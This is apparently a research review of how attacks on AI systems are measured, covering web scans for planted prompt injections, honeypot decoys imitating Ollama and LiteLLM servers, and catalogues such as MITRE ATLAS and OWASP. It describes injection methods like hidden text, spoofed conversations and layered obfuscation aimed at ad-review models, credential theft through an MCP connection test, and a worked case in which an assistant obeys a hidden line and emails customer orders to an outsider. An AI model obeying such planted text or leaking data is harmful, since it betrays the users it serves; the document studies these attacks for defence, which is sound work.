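In the table, the last column leaves out the runs that failed with an error.

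| Format of the page | Obeyed | Failed with an error | Obeyed, if no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| HTML, the page's code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Snapshot, an outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Raw response, the code plus the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The errors occurred because some pages were too long for the model once the code was included. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a model that fails in this way has not resisted the planted instructions. Leaving out the failed runs hardly changes the ranking, however, so plain text does seem to be riskier. The researchers' explanation is that plain text keeps the planted sentence but loses the code, which contains clues that the sentence isn't part of the article, such as a style setting that makes it invisible.

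The difference may be even larger than the table shows. Converting a page to plain text also removes its headers and most of its metadata, so any instructions in those parts could not have reached the model in that format. The rate among instructions that did reach it may therefore have been higher than 3.9%.

Small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), followed the planted instructions in 4.2% of runs across all formats. The rate was 0.6% for medium-sized models and 1.2% for large ones, which have 70 billion or more parameters. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, also had a rate of 0.6%, or 5 runs out of 800, so the gap between them and the large models could easily be due to chance. In plain text alone, the rate was 8.0% for small models and 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups.

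The closed-source models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for the small models. In six runs, a model identified the attack but still followed the instruction, for example by switching to German.

The test ran each model once on each page in each format, fewer than the three samples per prompt that *The Instability of Safety* recommends. The selection gave every distinct instruction an equal chance, whether its author had used it once or a thousand times, so the results describe the average distinct instruction rather than the average planted copy. None of the 13 models came from Google or Anthropic, so the test can't show how those companies' assistants would have behaved.

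The choice of task matters more. A model that only summarises a page cannot spend money or delete files. It also doesn't rank products, so a line such as the kettle seller's would have little to influence. Khodayari and colleagues say that other tasks could be more or less vulnerable than summarising. They did not test complete agents, whose operators can add safeguards but can also give them tools that make following a planted instruction more harmful.

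### Google's sweep

Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl with a smaller set of common attack phrases. Its model Gemini then classified the intent behind each match and judged whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and human reviewers checked the results. Using a model makes it practical to examine many matches, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that a model looking for planted instructions has to read them and may be influenced by them.

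Google reports a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026 but does not say how many cases it found. It describes the rest of its findings by category. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* gives an example of a prank, a page with instructions for visiting assistants to tweet like a baby bird. Other website owners want assistants to call their company the best. Others add useful context for AI summaries.

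Some site owners try to keep AI agents out. Most of these owners tell agents not to read the site, but one sends them to a page that never finishes loading, apparently to waste their operators' resources.

Google calls instructions "malicious" only if they try to steal or destroy data. It found few aimed at theft, and describes one of these as an experiment by the website's author. The instructions to delete a user's files seemed unlikely to work, and Google attributes most of them to individuals who were experimenting or joking.

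This definition is much narrower than the "offensive" category used by Khodayari and colleagues, which also includes promotion and useless output. Google would presumably classify a demand for random numbers as a prank or deterrence. Data theft was rare in both searches, but the percentage of "malicious" cases in one can't be compared with the percentage of "offensive" cases in the other.

### Unit 42's telemetry

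Unit 42 used telemetry, the data Palo Alto Networks collects in its security work, rather than searching an archive. It describes 12 cases in detail, including a page that impersonates a betting site, several that tell an AI to buy something or make a donation, and one that asks it to send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising planted instructions, a more alarming view than Google's.

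Part of the disagreement comes from how Unit 42 grades severity. It rates an instruction by the harm it would cause if an AI obeyed, regardless of how likely that is. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database therefore counts as critical even on a personal website where it may be a joke. Unit 42 classes 14.2% of what it found as attempts to destroy data, second only to irrelevant output at 28.6%. Google saw mostly pranks and experiments in similar instructions. The two accounts are compatible because Unit 42 describes what an instruction demands, while Google describes what its author probably expected.

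Unit 42's percentages are hard to use for anything more precise because the report gives no totals and does not explain how the team selected its material. It also does not make clear whether 14.2% refers to instructions, pages or websites, and the work of Khodayari and colleagues shows how much the unit of counting can matter. The third most common aim, getting past AI content moderation, has a share of 9.5% in the text but 5.5% in the chart's description. The higher figure is more plausible because it brings the chart's total close to 100%.

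The two studies also differ on concealment. Unit 42 found that 37.8% of the instructions were in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed only 8% of the page elements they could check as visible. The studies examined different material and defined visibility differently. Unit 42 counts footer text as visible, while noting that people tend to overlook it.

One instruction in both collections asks the AI to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Khodayari and colleagues classify it as system disruption, a category they consider offensive, while Unit 42 gives it the lowest of its four severity ratings.

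Unit 42's strongest evidence of criminal intent is a page it first reported in December 2025. The page advertises "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. Its code contains 24 attempts to persuade an AI system that the advertisement has already passed review. Some use invisible text, others repeat the message in several languages, and one encodes the message so that a script can decode it in the browser. The page's author numbered these methods as layers in the code.

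The page was evidently more than a prank, since it was meant to sell something and its author had worked hard to get it approved. But Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack deceiving an ad-checking system in real use.

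## Decoy AI servers and what they record

An attack on a server arrives as a network request that normally only the server's owner can see, whereas anyone can search a public web page for planted instructions. Researchers who want to record attacks on servers therefore set up honeypots, decoys that usually imitate a machine someone uses to run a model and has left open to strangers.

Leaving an Ollama server open to the internet is a believable mistake. When Elzer and colleagues wrote their paper, the search engine Shodan listed nearly 20,000 machines running Ollama that anyone could reach. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) explain in *InferD* that Ollama at first accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but the documented way to share a model with colleagues opens it to the whole network, still without a password.

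### What a decoy has to imitate

Other software communicates with an AI server through its API, a fixed set of requests and reply formats. A visitor to an Ollama server can ask which version it runs, list its models, download another model or send a prompt. Ollure, the decoy that Elzer and colleagues built, answers all these requests in Ollama's formats, including the error messages. It lists several well-known models but contains none of them.

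The decoy's timing also has to be realistic, because a stored reply is ready almost at once, while a real model needs seconds. The researchers timed ten calls of each type and built similar delays into Ollure. It waits 2.1 to 2.9 seconds to simulate evaluating a prompt, and another 52 to 54 seconds if the visitor chooses a model that is supposedly not in memory yet. A simulated download of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 512 seconds.

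Elzer and colleagues used test prompts that included "hi", a question about the number of US states and another about the letter r in "strawberry". GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet-wide scanning, had already recorded nearly identical prompts on its own Ollama decoys, so the researchers seem to have timed prompts that scanners actually send.

Ollure has two versions. The low-interaction version gives a fixed reply to every prompt and shows the same list of models whatever the visitor does. The medium-interaction version tracks each visitor as long as the gaps between requests stay under 30 minutes, and adds any model the visitor "downloads" to the list. It also uses pattern rules to recognise simple arithmetic and requests to repeat a word, so a visitor who asks for seven times eight should get 56 rather than a stock answer.

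Some decoys imitate several companies' products at once. Cobalt, a security company, describes one that answers in the formats of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Cobalt explains that attackers usually don't know what they have found, so they try several formats and test stolen keys on one provider after another. A decoy that understood only one format would lose many of them after the first request.

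### Why designers leave out the model

Some decoys use a real model, which could answer any question. *VelLMes* (Sladić, Valeros and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that imitates conventional services and uses a language model to write their replies.

Hammouchi and Lenzini think a decoy that imitates an AI service should not run a real model. A model costs money to run, its response times vary, and its answers change between runs, which makes the records harder to analyse. Their main objection is that strangers could jailbreak and misuse the model, so the researchers would be supplying the service whose abuse they want to study.

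The decoy InferD draws its answers from fixed pools of 40 to 60 prepared replies to prompts and 15 to 20 versions of the model list. It changes details such as identification numbers so that repeated requests don't get identical answers. It records any code or command that a visitor submits but never runs it. The operating system also blocks every new outgoing connection, so attackers could not use InferD to reach other machines even if its code had a bug.

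InferD can't answer questions that require reasoning, and it replies within milliseconds. A careful attacker could use either weakness to recognise it as a decoy.

### Ollure's 84 days

Elzer and colleagues ran one decoy of each version in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and another pair on a university network. From 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

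| What the visitor requested | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the server or its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| A response to a prompt or other text | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Downloading, creating, uploading or deleting a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

The requests for information are mostly scanning, not all of it hostile, and most of the prompts look like tests. Of the 52,994 requests to the single-prompt interface, 31,639 are sums, and many others ask the model to repeat a number or spell a string backwards. In 144 chat requests, visitors checked whether the model could remember a word.

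Only 19 prompts asked for harmful content, such as instructions for making an illegal drug, but visitors tried 501 times to download models altered to remove their refusals. Ollure is therefore a poor source of new jailbreaks. People have little reason to try jailbreaks on an unprotected server, where they can request a model that doesn't refuse.

The researchers don't give a total for exploitation, but their counts allow a rough estimate. In 82 download requests, the visitor entered a file path or web address in place of a model's name. Adding every request to create, upload or delete a model brings the total to 233, less than 0.1% of all traffic. That total includes some harmless tests and leaves out attacks made through prompts, which are harder to count. For example, visitors asked about the model or the system it ran on in 4,148 prompts, a category that covers both "What model are you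 exactly?" and attempts to extract passwords.

Many of the attacks would also work on servers without AI. Some visitors entered file paths, hoping the server would reveal private keys or cloud passwords. Others tried server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address, often one inside its owner's private network that the attacker can't reach directly. A few hid commands in the description of a new model to make the server mine cryptocurrency.

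Other attacks were specific to language models. In 29 requests, visitors created a model with the same name as an existing official one, either to test their permissions or to trick the owner into using an altered copy. Another 27 requests contained text that would make the model ask its users for Bitcoin, a tactic the researchers call "begware". Some visitors used role-play or switched languages to obtain the system prompt or an earlier user's conversation, and others tried to make the model read and write files.

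All of these are attempts, because Ollure had no files or model for anyone to reach. Even the attacker's target can be unclear. One visitor put CVE numbers into model names, but some did not exist and others belonged to unrelated flaws.

### One address with 63,690 requests

Addresses sent Ollure an average of 104 requests each, but few sent close to that number. The median number of requests from an address to a decoy was 2 for the low-interaction version and 3 for the medium-interaction version. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single low-interaction decoy, which must have been the one in Frankfurt because the university's received only 47,134 requests in total.

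That address produced 22% of the traffic in the whole study and 41% of the traffic on its decoy. It also distorts the comparison between the two versions. In Frankfurt, the low-interaction decoy received 2.3 times as many requests as the medium-interaction one, but without this address the ratio would be 1.4. Across both sites, the two versions attracted similar numbers of addresses, 1,799 and 1,859. Elzer and colleagues associate the extra traffic on the low-interaction version with programs that kept retrying. Downloads were even more concentrated, with one decoy receiving 3,593 of the 3,832 requests.

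GreyNoise's Ollama decoys recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" between October 2025 and January 2026, but two addresses produced 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days. Requests from these addresses tried the names of more than 73 models and mostly contained harmless test questions. GreyNoise thinks whoever sent them was looking for misconfigured servers that would give free access to commercial models. It attributes the campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had previously been used to exploit many known software flaws.

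A smaller campaign in the same data used SSRF from 62 addresses in 27 countries. GreyNoise judges these visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they used a standard service for testing whether a server has the flaw. So the visitors who said "hi" may have been more dangerous than those who tried to exploit the flaw. GreyNoise's judgements about both groups depend on what it knew about their tools and past behaviour, which a decoy's own log would not contain.

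Elzer and colleagues also mention HIVE-AI, a decoy that imitates five AI services. Its designers used it mainly to test a system for analysing attacks. The decoy ran at one site for 20 days and received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses. That is 834 requests a day, close to Ollure's average of 866 per decoy. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Ollure's average would have been 676 without its busiest visitor.

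Counts of addresses are less sensitive to a single persistent visitor, but they don't measure the number of attackers, because one attacker can use many addresses at once. The addresses can also be recorded incorrectly. Hammouchi and Lenzini warn that a decoy installed in a standard software container, a common way to isolate a program, records the container's gateway as the source of every request. The mistake is easy to miss because there is no error message and the records look complete. Hammouchi and Lenzini changed InferD's network settings to avoid it.

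### InferD and the program that looked for keys

InferD has two "surfaces", which should attract different visitors. The first imitates nine programs that people run themselves, including Ollama, and scanners can find these through their open ports. The second imitates five commercial or agent interfaces, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Visitors are supposed to need a key, so the researchers expected this surface to attract people who had stolen one.

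Hammouchi and Lenzini prepared keys that have no legitimate use. Each planted key is unique, so if somebody tries one, the researchers can tell which copy was stolen. Some of InferD's replies also contain a unique marker. If the marker turned up in a later request, it would suggest that the visitor had passed the reply through another AI model.

In eight weeks between May and July 2026, InferD received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. Nobody used a planted key, no marker came back, and no AI agent carried out a series of tool calls. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the researchers had not left the keys where thieves look for them, and they describe the deployment as a test of the system rather than a measurement of attacks.

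Another decoy that ran in the same months had a different result. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a short summary that doesn't name the researchers, reports that 24 of about 1,000 sources exploited the decoy and that somebody later used three stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account. Visitors to that decoy could run commands and read files, which probably made the credentials easier to find. The summary describes the method in too little detail to check this.

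InferD's most interesting find came from its imitation of LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to several AI providers. A LiteLLM server may hold a company's keys for all of these providers. It can also connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give AI agents access to software and data. In vulnerable versions, the function for testing these connections will start any program a visitor specifies.

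Three addresses tried to use this function in 601 requests, each carrying a program designed to steal credentials. The program would have searched the machine for about 80 named settings used by companies such as OpenAI and Amazon, then used any cloud identity it found to open stores of further secrets. It would have returned the results to the attacker inside the description of an invented tool. A firewall that checks for suspicious outgoing connections would have missed them, because they would have been sent as the reply to the attacker's own request.

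InferD ran none of this but stored the requests, so the researchers could work out what the program did by reading its code. They found two versions. The second appeared three days after the first and added functions for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, so somebody was evidently still developing the program. All three addresses also used the same unusual name for their software, which suggests a shared tool but does not prove that one person controlled them.

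InferD flagged all 601 requests without needing a signature for this program, because it checks every request for general warning signs, such as embedded code or an unexpected command. It also flagged code submitted to its imitation of Jupyter, a program for running code in a web browser, but did not save that code, so nobody could examine it later.

### What security companies recorded

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* also reports attacks on LiteLLM's connection test, but the program Wiz captured installed cryptocurrency-mining software instead of stealing keys. Two groups with separate decoys recorded attacks on the same function, which is better evidence of an established method than 601 requests from three addresses.

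Wiz, a cloud security company, appears to use high-interaction decoys. It describes programs that started on its machines and what the intruders did next, such as taking LiteLLM's master key from the computer's memory. Ollure and InferD could not have recorded these later steps because attackers never gain control of anything on them.

Even so, Wiz did not capture the prompts behind some of the attacks it reports. In these attacks, prompt injections made AI agents contact a server the attacker controlled. This contact showed the attacker that the injection had worked, even if he couldn't see the agent's answer. Wiz recorded the resulting commands, but the example prompt in its report is a reconstruction. The report also gives no totals, so readers can't tell how common any of the attacks it describes were.

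Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attempted attacks on decoys in several regions. Almost 3,000 tried to make LiteLLM send its keys to the attacker's server. Nearly 600 others targeted a flaw made public on 10 April 2026, the first of them within five days. According to the headline in Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026), hundreds of attempts came on the day of the patch. Zenity's total of nearly 600 covers six weeks, so it can't support the claim of a one-day rush without a daily breakdown.

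Some visitors to Zenity's decoys wanted to use the AI systems for their own work. One directed an autonomous hacking agent at a French online shop and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. A group that had run out of paid credits used a decoy as a backup for its own AI agents. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use Ollure to attack a third party, perhaps because the server can only do sums and repeat words, which doesn't help with hacking.

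Companies have also set up decoys for MCP. In autumn 2025, GreyNoise reported that scanners found its three MCP decoys within days, but none tried an attack specific to the protocol. Techzine reports that by the end of January 2026, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic in another company's records. As for real servers, Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April, some of which offered direct access to databases or let visitors run commands.

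Logs from ordinary servers can help check whether decoys attract unusual attention. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) examined 14 days of records from a small web server with no AI software and found about 200 AI-related requests, including correctly formed MCP opening messages from 49 addresses. The scanners were evidently trying large numbers of machines without knowing what was on them. The server could record only their first step because it had nothing to answer them with.

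### Attacks that seldom reach a decoy

Decoys are good at recording automated attacks because a program that tries thousands of servers will probably try the decoy too. But an attacker targeting a particular company has no reason to visit an anonymous server. He will look for that company's own assistant, which may be available only to its staff or customers. If he gets in, the evidence will be in the company's logs.

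Attacks on hosted chatbots bypass decoys in the same way. Someone trying to jailbreak ChatGPT sends the prompt to OpenAI through ChatGPT itself. InferD's imitation of OpenAI's interface might attract a person with a stolen key but would not attract an ordinary user.

Elzer and colleagues found no indirect prompt injections either. Ollure waits for requests and never opens web pages or email, so the kettle seller's hidden line could not reach it. To record such attacks, a decoy would have to read other people's content as a real assistant does. It would also have to run a model, or a convincing substitute, to show what happened next.

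## How catalogues classify attacks

InferD recorded 601 requests that tried to steal keys through LiteLLM's connection test. A researcher measuring how often this happens needs the dates and addresses of all 601, while an administrator protecting a server needs one good description of the method and of what would stop it. Catalogues provide such descriptions, and their editors have to decide which attacks are similar enough to share one.

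### From an attack to an entry in ATLAS

Like ATT&CK, ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics (goals) and techniques (ways of achieving them). CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security staff, opens with an early case from 2020. Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud computing resources. The team queried the model enough to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused.

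An analyst turns a story like this into a case study by dividing it into steps and matching each one with a tactic and a technique. Querying the model would come under AI Model Access, the tactic of gaining some level of access to a model. Building the copy is the technique Create Proxy AI Model, which serves AI Attack Staging, the tactic that covers preparations. The last step is the technique Evade AI Model. MITRE took all of the 16 tactics except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging from ATT&CK. The tactics it took, such as Credential Access and Exfiltration (stealing data), are goals an intruder could have on any computer.

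Some techniques have sub-techniques. In the financial fraud catalogue that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense modelled on ATT&CK, if people carry out the same behaviour in several distinct ways, the behaviour is the technique and each way is a sub-technique. In ATLAS, the sub-techniques of LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) include direct and indirect injection.

ATLAS also lists mitigations, which *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) defines as concepts and technologies that can stop a technique from succeeding. One is a "bill of materials" that lists for customers the models and datasets that went into a product. Another is logging access to a model. Logging doesn't block anything by itself, so the category is a little wider than its definition.

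A case study lists an attack's techniques in order, and since 2021 each technique's page has shown examples from the case studies, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release note. A defender can look up a technique, find an attack that used it and see what the attacker did next.

MITRE can add a technique if no existing one fits a step. Colter and colleagues added four after studying a new group of cases in 2024. An attacker can use two of these together, Discover LLM Hallucinations and Publish Hallucinated Entities, by finding a name that a model tends to invent, such as the name of a software package, and publishing something harmful under it.

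Cataloguing behaviour instead of flaws also let MITRE record one of the 2024 cases without settling whether the software was flawed. Ray, a program for running AI workloads on groups of computers, had an interface that did not check whether a visitor had permission to start a job. Security scans did not look for this because of a dispute over whether it was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, unknown attackers used the interface to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate of almost $1 billion for the computing time.

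### Who submits and who decides

Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new tools that make submitting them easier. It also reports that MITRE now publishes monthly releases and has a faster process for investigating major events. It doesn't explain how reviewers choose between submissions.

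On its *Contribute* page for ATT&CK, MITRE asks for a short description of the behaviour, evidence that real attackers used it, the closest existing technique and an explanation of the difference. Contributors must search the catalogue first and tell MITRE which entries they checked. MITRE uses many submissions to improve existing entries rather than create new ones. This keeps duplicates out, but it means that a hundred reports of the same behaviour may add only a few references to one page.

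MITRE's staff also map cases themselves. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes their work on incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without constant supervision. They matched the behaviour in the incidents with ATLAS techniques, drew the sequence of each attack and looked for "chokepoints", techniques the attackers relied on. A defence at a chokepoint should hinder several attacks. The method depends on consistent classification, because analysts can easily miss a chokepoint if they file the same behaviour under different techniques.

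### What the maturity label tells a reader

MITRE has labelled techniques by the strength of the evidence for their use since version 5.0.0. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) page defines three levels:

| Label | Evidence that the label requires |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system |
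| Realized | An attacker used it in a real incident |

MITRE would accept only techniques from the last row into ATT&CK, which excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and anything that only red teams have done. ATLAS includes these, which makes it more useful as an early warning, since attackers may take up a method after researchers publish it. But readers who ignore the labels could assume that criminals already use every technique listed. Readers can now filter techniques by level on the ATLAS website.

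A technique needs only one real incident to count as "Realized", so the label doesn't distinguish a technique used once from one that thousands of people use every day. MITRE's definitions don't include frequencies.

The 57 case studies include tests as well as real attacks, so their total is not a count of incidents. CyberDefenders calls them "real attacks on real systems, not hypotheticals", but its opening example is Microsoft's test of its own model. Colter and colleagues more accurately describe the 2024 additions as real attacks or realistic red-team exercises.

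### How large ATLAS is

A copy of the data file for version 2026.05, which MITRE (2026) last modified on 27 May, contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques. CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques in that release, including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), an August guide from the security training company EC-Council, gives the same totals and lists 35 mitigations. It gives no version number, so it may also be describing the May release. In the table, the November 2025 figures come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, and the earliest figures come from MITRE's launch note, *June 2021* (2021).

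| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | About 69 | 35 | 57 |

EC-Council's figure of 170 techniques includes sub-techniques, but the September 2025 figure of 66 does not, so comparing the two makes it look as though the catalogue more than doubled. It grew by a little over 50%, whether or not sub-techniques are counted.

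Cunningham and Dotter credit the centre's Secure AI project with helping to develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies by April 2026. Sixteen organisations contributed, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. Because the catalogue's growth partly reflects this organised effort, it is a poor measure of how many attacks there were.

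### Catalogues built from other units

An ATLAS technique describes something an attacker does. Other organisations have built their catalogues around risks, terms, features of prompts or research papers, and these catalogues help answer different questions.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models. In the 2025 edition, prompt injection ranks first (LLM01), sensitive information disclosure second (LLM02) and excessive agency sixth (LLM06). Excessive agency means giving a model more permissions or independence than its task requires. The list is short enough for a developer to work through before releasing a product, but it does not catalogue individual attacks, and a risk's rank does not measure how often it occurs.

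OWASP's codes also change meaning between editions. Vectra AI's comparison of catalogues matches data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, with LLM03. That is correct for the 2023 list, but in the 2025 edition LLM03 refers to supply-chain risks, such as components from an untrustworthy supplier. A CVE number keeps referring to the same flaw, whereas an OWASP code recorded without its year may be ambiguous.

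Vassilev and colleagues organised the US standards institute's terminology around concepts. They define an attack partly by what the attacker wants, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its output or obtaining private data. This helps researchers check that they mean the same thing by "indirect prompt injection". But the terminology doesn't include cases of what happened to particular companies.

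The AI security company HiddenLayer found both ATLAS and the OWASP list too coarse for defending against individual prompts. Its *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* proposes a more detailed scheme that would fit beneath the prompt injection entries in both. The smallest unit is the text of a prompt. A technique is a pattern that many prompts share, such as "refusal suppression", which forbids the model to use refusal wording. A tactic is a group of related techniques, whereas in ATLAS it is the attacker's goal.

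HiddenLayer records an attack's goal in a separate layer, called objectives, because analysts can see a prompt's wording but usually can't see its author's intent. An analyst can first record that a prompt forbids refusals, and add "data theft" or "reputation harm" only if other evidence supports it. This avoids guessing at motives, a problem in the web scans.

One prompt can use several of the techniques HiddenLayer lists, so the percentages for individual techniques can add up to more than 100%. The categories also don't separate attacks from harmless prompts. HiddenLayer points out that an innocent prompt may fit one of them, and that a malicious prompt may use no special technique, as when someone trying to steal data simply asks for it.

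Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, organises its *Language Model Security Database* by research paper. Each of the 985 entries has a short summary of the findings, a source and the models tested. New papers wait in a queue until a person reviews and approves them. The measurements are the researchers' own unless an entry mentions independent verification.

Many of these papers describe attacks. One shows how a single interaction stored in an agent's memory can influence its later answers. Others cover different subjects, such as models that refuse harmless requests, or tests of software for removing personal details from scanned documents. The database is a convenient way to find which models researchers have tested against a method, but its 985 entries are not a count of attack techniques, because two papers about the same attack would have two entries and a paper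 that compared 20 attacks would have one.

### One leak in three catalogues

Suppose the owner of the kettle shop uses an assistant that can read his files and send email. A stranger posing as a supplier sends him a price list. White text at the bottom imitates an earlier conversation in which the owner approved sending his latest customer orders to an outside address. When the owner asks for a summary of the price list, the assistant also sends the orders to that address.

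The raw record consists of the stranger's email, the assistant's log and the message the assistant sent. The table shows one reasonable way to code them.

| | ATLAS | OWASP, 2025 edition | HiddenLayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect), then Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | LLM01, LLM02 and LLM06 | Conversation Spoofing, under the tactic Context Manipulation; objective: data theft |
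| Information kept | The order of the attacker's steps | The weaknesses a developer should fix | How the text misled the model |
| Information lost | The false conversation | The order of events and the wording | Whether the attack worked, and the permissions that made it possible |

The HiddenLayer codes describe the prompt, not its result, so an analyst using only those codes couldn't tell whether the assistant had followed the hidden text or ignored it. The OWASP codes would be the same if a tester had found the weakness before anyone exploited it. The ATLAS codes don't show how many customers were affected or whether anyone misused their details, although a case study can include this in its text.

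Promptfoo would have no entry for the leak unless somebody published research about it.

Two careful coders could disagree even when they use the same catalogue. In ATLAS, one might choose "indirect" because the instruction came from a third party's document, while the other might prefer a newer sub-technique, "triggered", because nothing happened until the owner asked for a summary. They could also classify the theft differently, because it fits both Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation and LLM Data Leakage, which EC-Council describes as using prompts to make a model leak private data.

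The OWASP list is hard to apply consistently when a form allows only one code. A coder who focuses on the cause will choose prompt injection, one who focuses on the harm will choose information disclosure, and one who asks why a price list could trigger an email will choose excessive agency. A yearly chart made from such forms would partly reflect how the coders think.

HiddenLayer's scheme lists Tool Call Spoofing and Conversation Spoofing as separate techniques. If the white text had also imitated output from the owner's email program, the coders might have disagreed about which technique fitted better. They would still have agreed on the tactic, because HiddenLayer puts both techniques under Context Manipulation. Broad categories tend to produce better agreement for this reason, but they give less detail.

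### How well coders agree

Apparently no one has published a study of how often people agree when they independently map the same attacks to ATLAS. The coders in the study by Shen and colleagues agreed closely, but they only had to decide whether a prompt was a jailbreak. Someone mapping an attack to ATLAS has to divide it into steps and choose from about 170 techniques and sub-techniques for each step.

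Published guides to ATLAS assign some techniques to different tactics. EC-Council puts prompt injection under Execution, the tactic of running malicious code or instructions, while Vectra AI puts it under Initial Access, the tactic of getting a first foothold. EC-Council lists tricking a model into a wrong output under Initial Access, and Vectra AI lists it under Impact. Both classifications may be defensible because one technique can serve several goals, but a count of attacks by tactic would depend on which guide the coder used.

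Outdated labels may explain part of the difference. Vectra AI's guide describes the November 2025 release but still lists LLM Plugin Compromise, a technique MITRE had renamed in September. The guide also codes jailbreaks as prompt injection, although Colter and colleagues refer to a separate ATLAS technique called LLM Jailbreak. Willison complained about the same confusion between the two terms.

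MITRE's researchers acknowledge the same difficulty in related work. *Thanks for contributing to attack-control-framework-mappings*, a note from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense for volunteers who match security measures with ATT&CK techniques, warns that mapping "can be a subjective process". The centre also uses the term "ambiguous technique" for behaviour whose visible traces don't show whether the intent was malicious. For example, the kettle shop's assistant might send customer orders to the accountant every Friday, and the log entry would look much like the one for the theft.

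A catalogue's editors could easily measure how consistently people apply its categories. They would give the same 50 or 100 raw records to two people who had not discussed them, then publish the level of agreement separately for tactics, techniques and sub-techniques. If the two agreed that attacks were prompt injection but not on whether they were "indirect" or "triggered", readers would know to trust only the broader category.

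### Whether to share one vocabulary

The main argument for a shared vocabulary is that people can't combine their records without one. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, reports that teams without shared terms often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. It suggests ATLAS as a remedy, but its claim rests on experience and it gives no data. The web scans are firmer evidence, because each team used its own categories, so nobody can put their percentages on one chart.

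ATLAS would have solved only part of that problem. A demand to print "cabbage" five million times and a demand for stored passwords are both indirect prompt injections. An analyst could separate them by adding a technique for the intended effect, such as Denial of AI Service for the first. But ATLAS codes would not have settled the main disagreement between Google and Unit 42, which was over what the people who wrote the injections intended.

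The objection is that a young field doesn't yet know which categories it needs. For example, the name LLM Plugin Compromise suited chatbots with add-on programs, but by 2025 many models could use a wide range of tools, and an attacker could misuse a tool without compromising it. MITRE renamed the technique AI Agent Tool Invocation. The same release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, including the one for stealing data through an agent's tools. An analyst who classified the kettle shop's leak a month before that release would have had to use a less accurate label.

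Long-established catalogues have this problem too. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth (hiding from defenders) and Defense Impairment (disabling their tools). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) page calls this one of the biggest changes in the release. The security company SCYTHE thinks the distinction is real and useful, but warns that every detection rule, report and chart that mentions the old tactic now has to point to one of the new ones. Somebody has to look at each case to choose the right tactic, so searching and replacing the name won't work.

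The change also created a difference between ATT&CK and ATLAS, at least temporarily. Colter and colleagues had promised in 2024 that ATLAS would follow each new version of ATT&CK, but the May 2026 release of ATLAS still listed Defense Evasion a month after the split.

These drawbacks are a reason to share broad categories and leave the details flexible, rather than to give up on sharing. Under HiddenLayer's proposal, companies could exchange records using the ATLAS code for prompt injection while researchers continued to argue about the techniques within that category. Citing the ATLAS version with any count, as CyberDefenders advises, would also help, as would citing it with individual codes.

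The most useful precaution is to keep the raw record. If the kettle shop's analyst saved the stranger's email and the assistant's log, she could reclassify the leak whenever the categories changed. She couldn't tell from the code for LLM Plugin Compromise alone whether the attacker had tampered with the email program or persuaded the assistant to use it.

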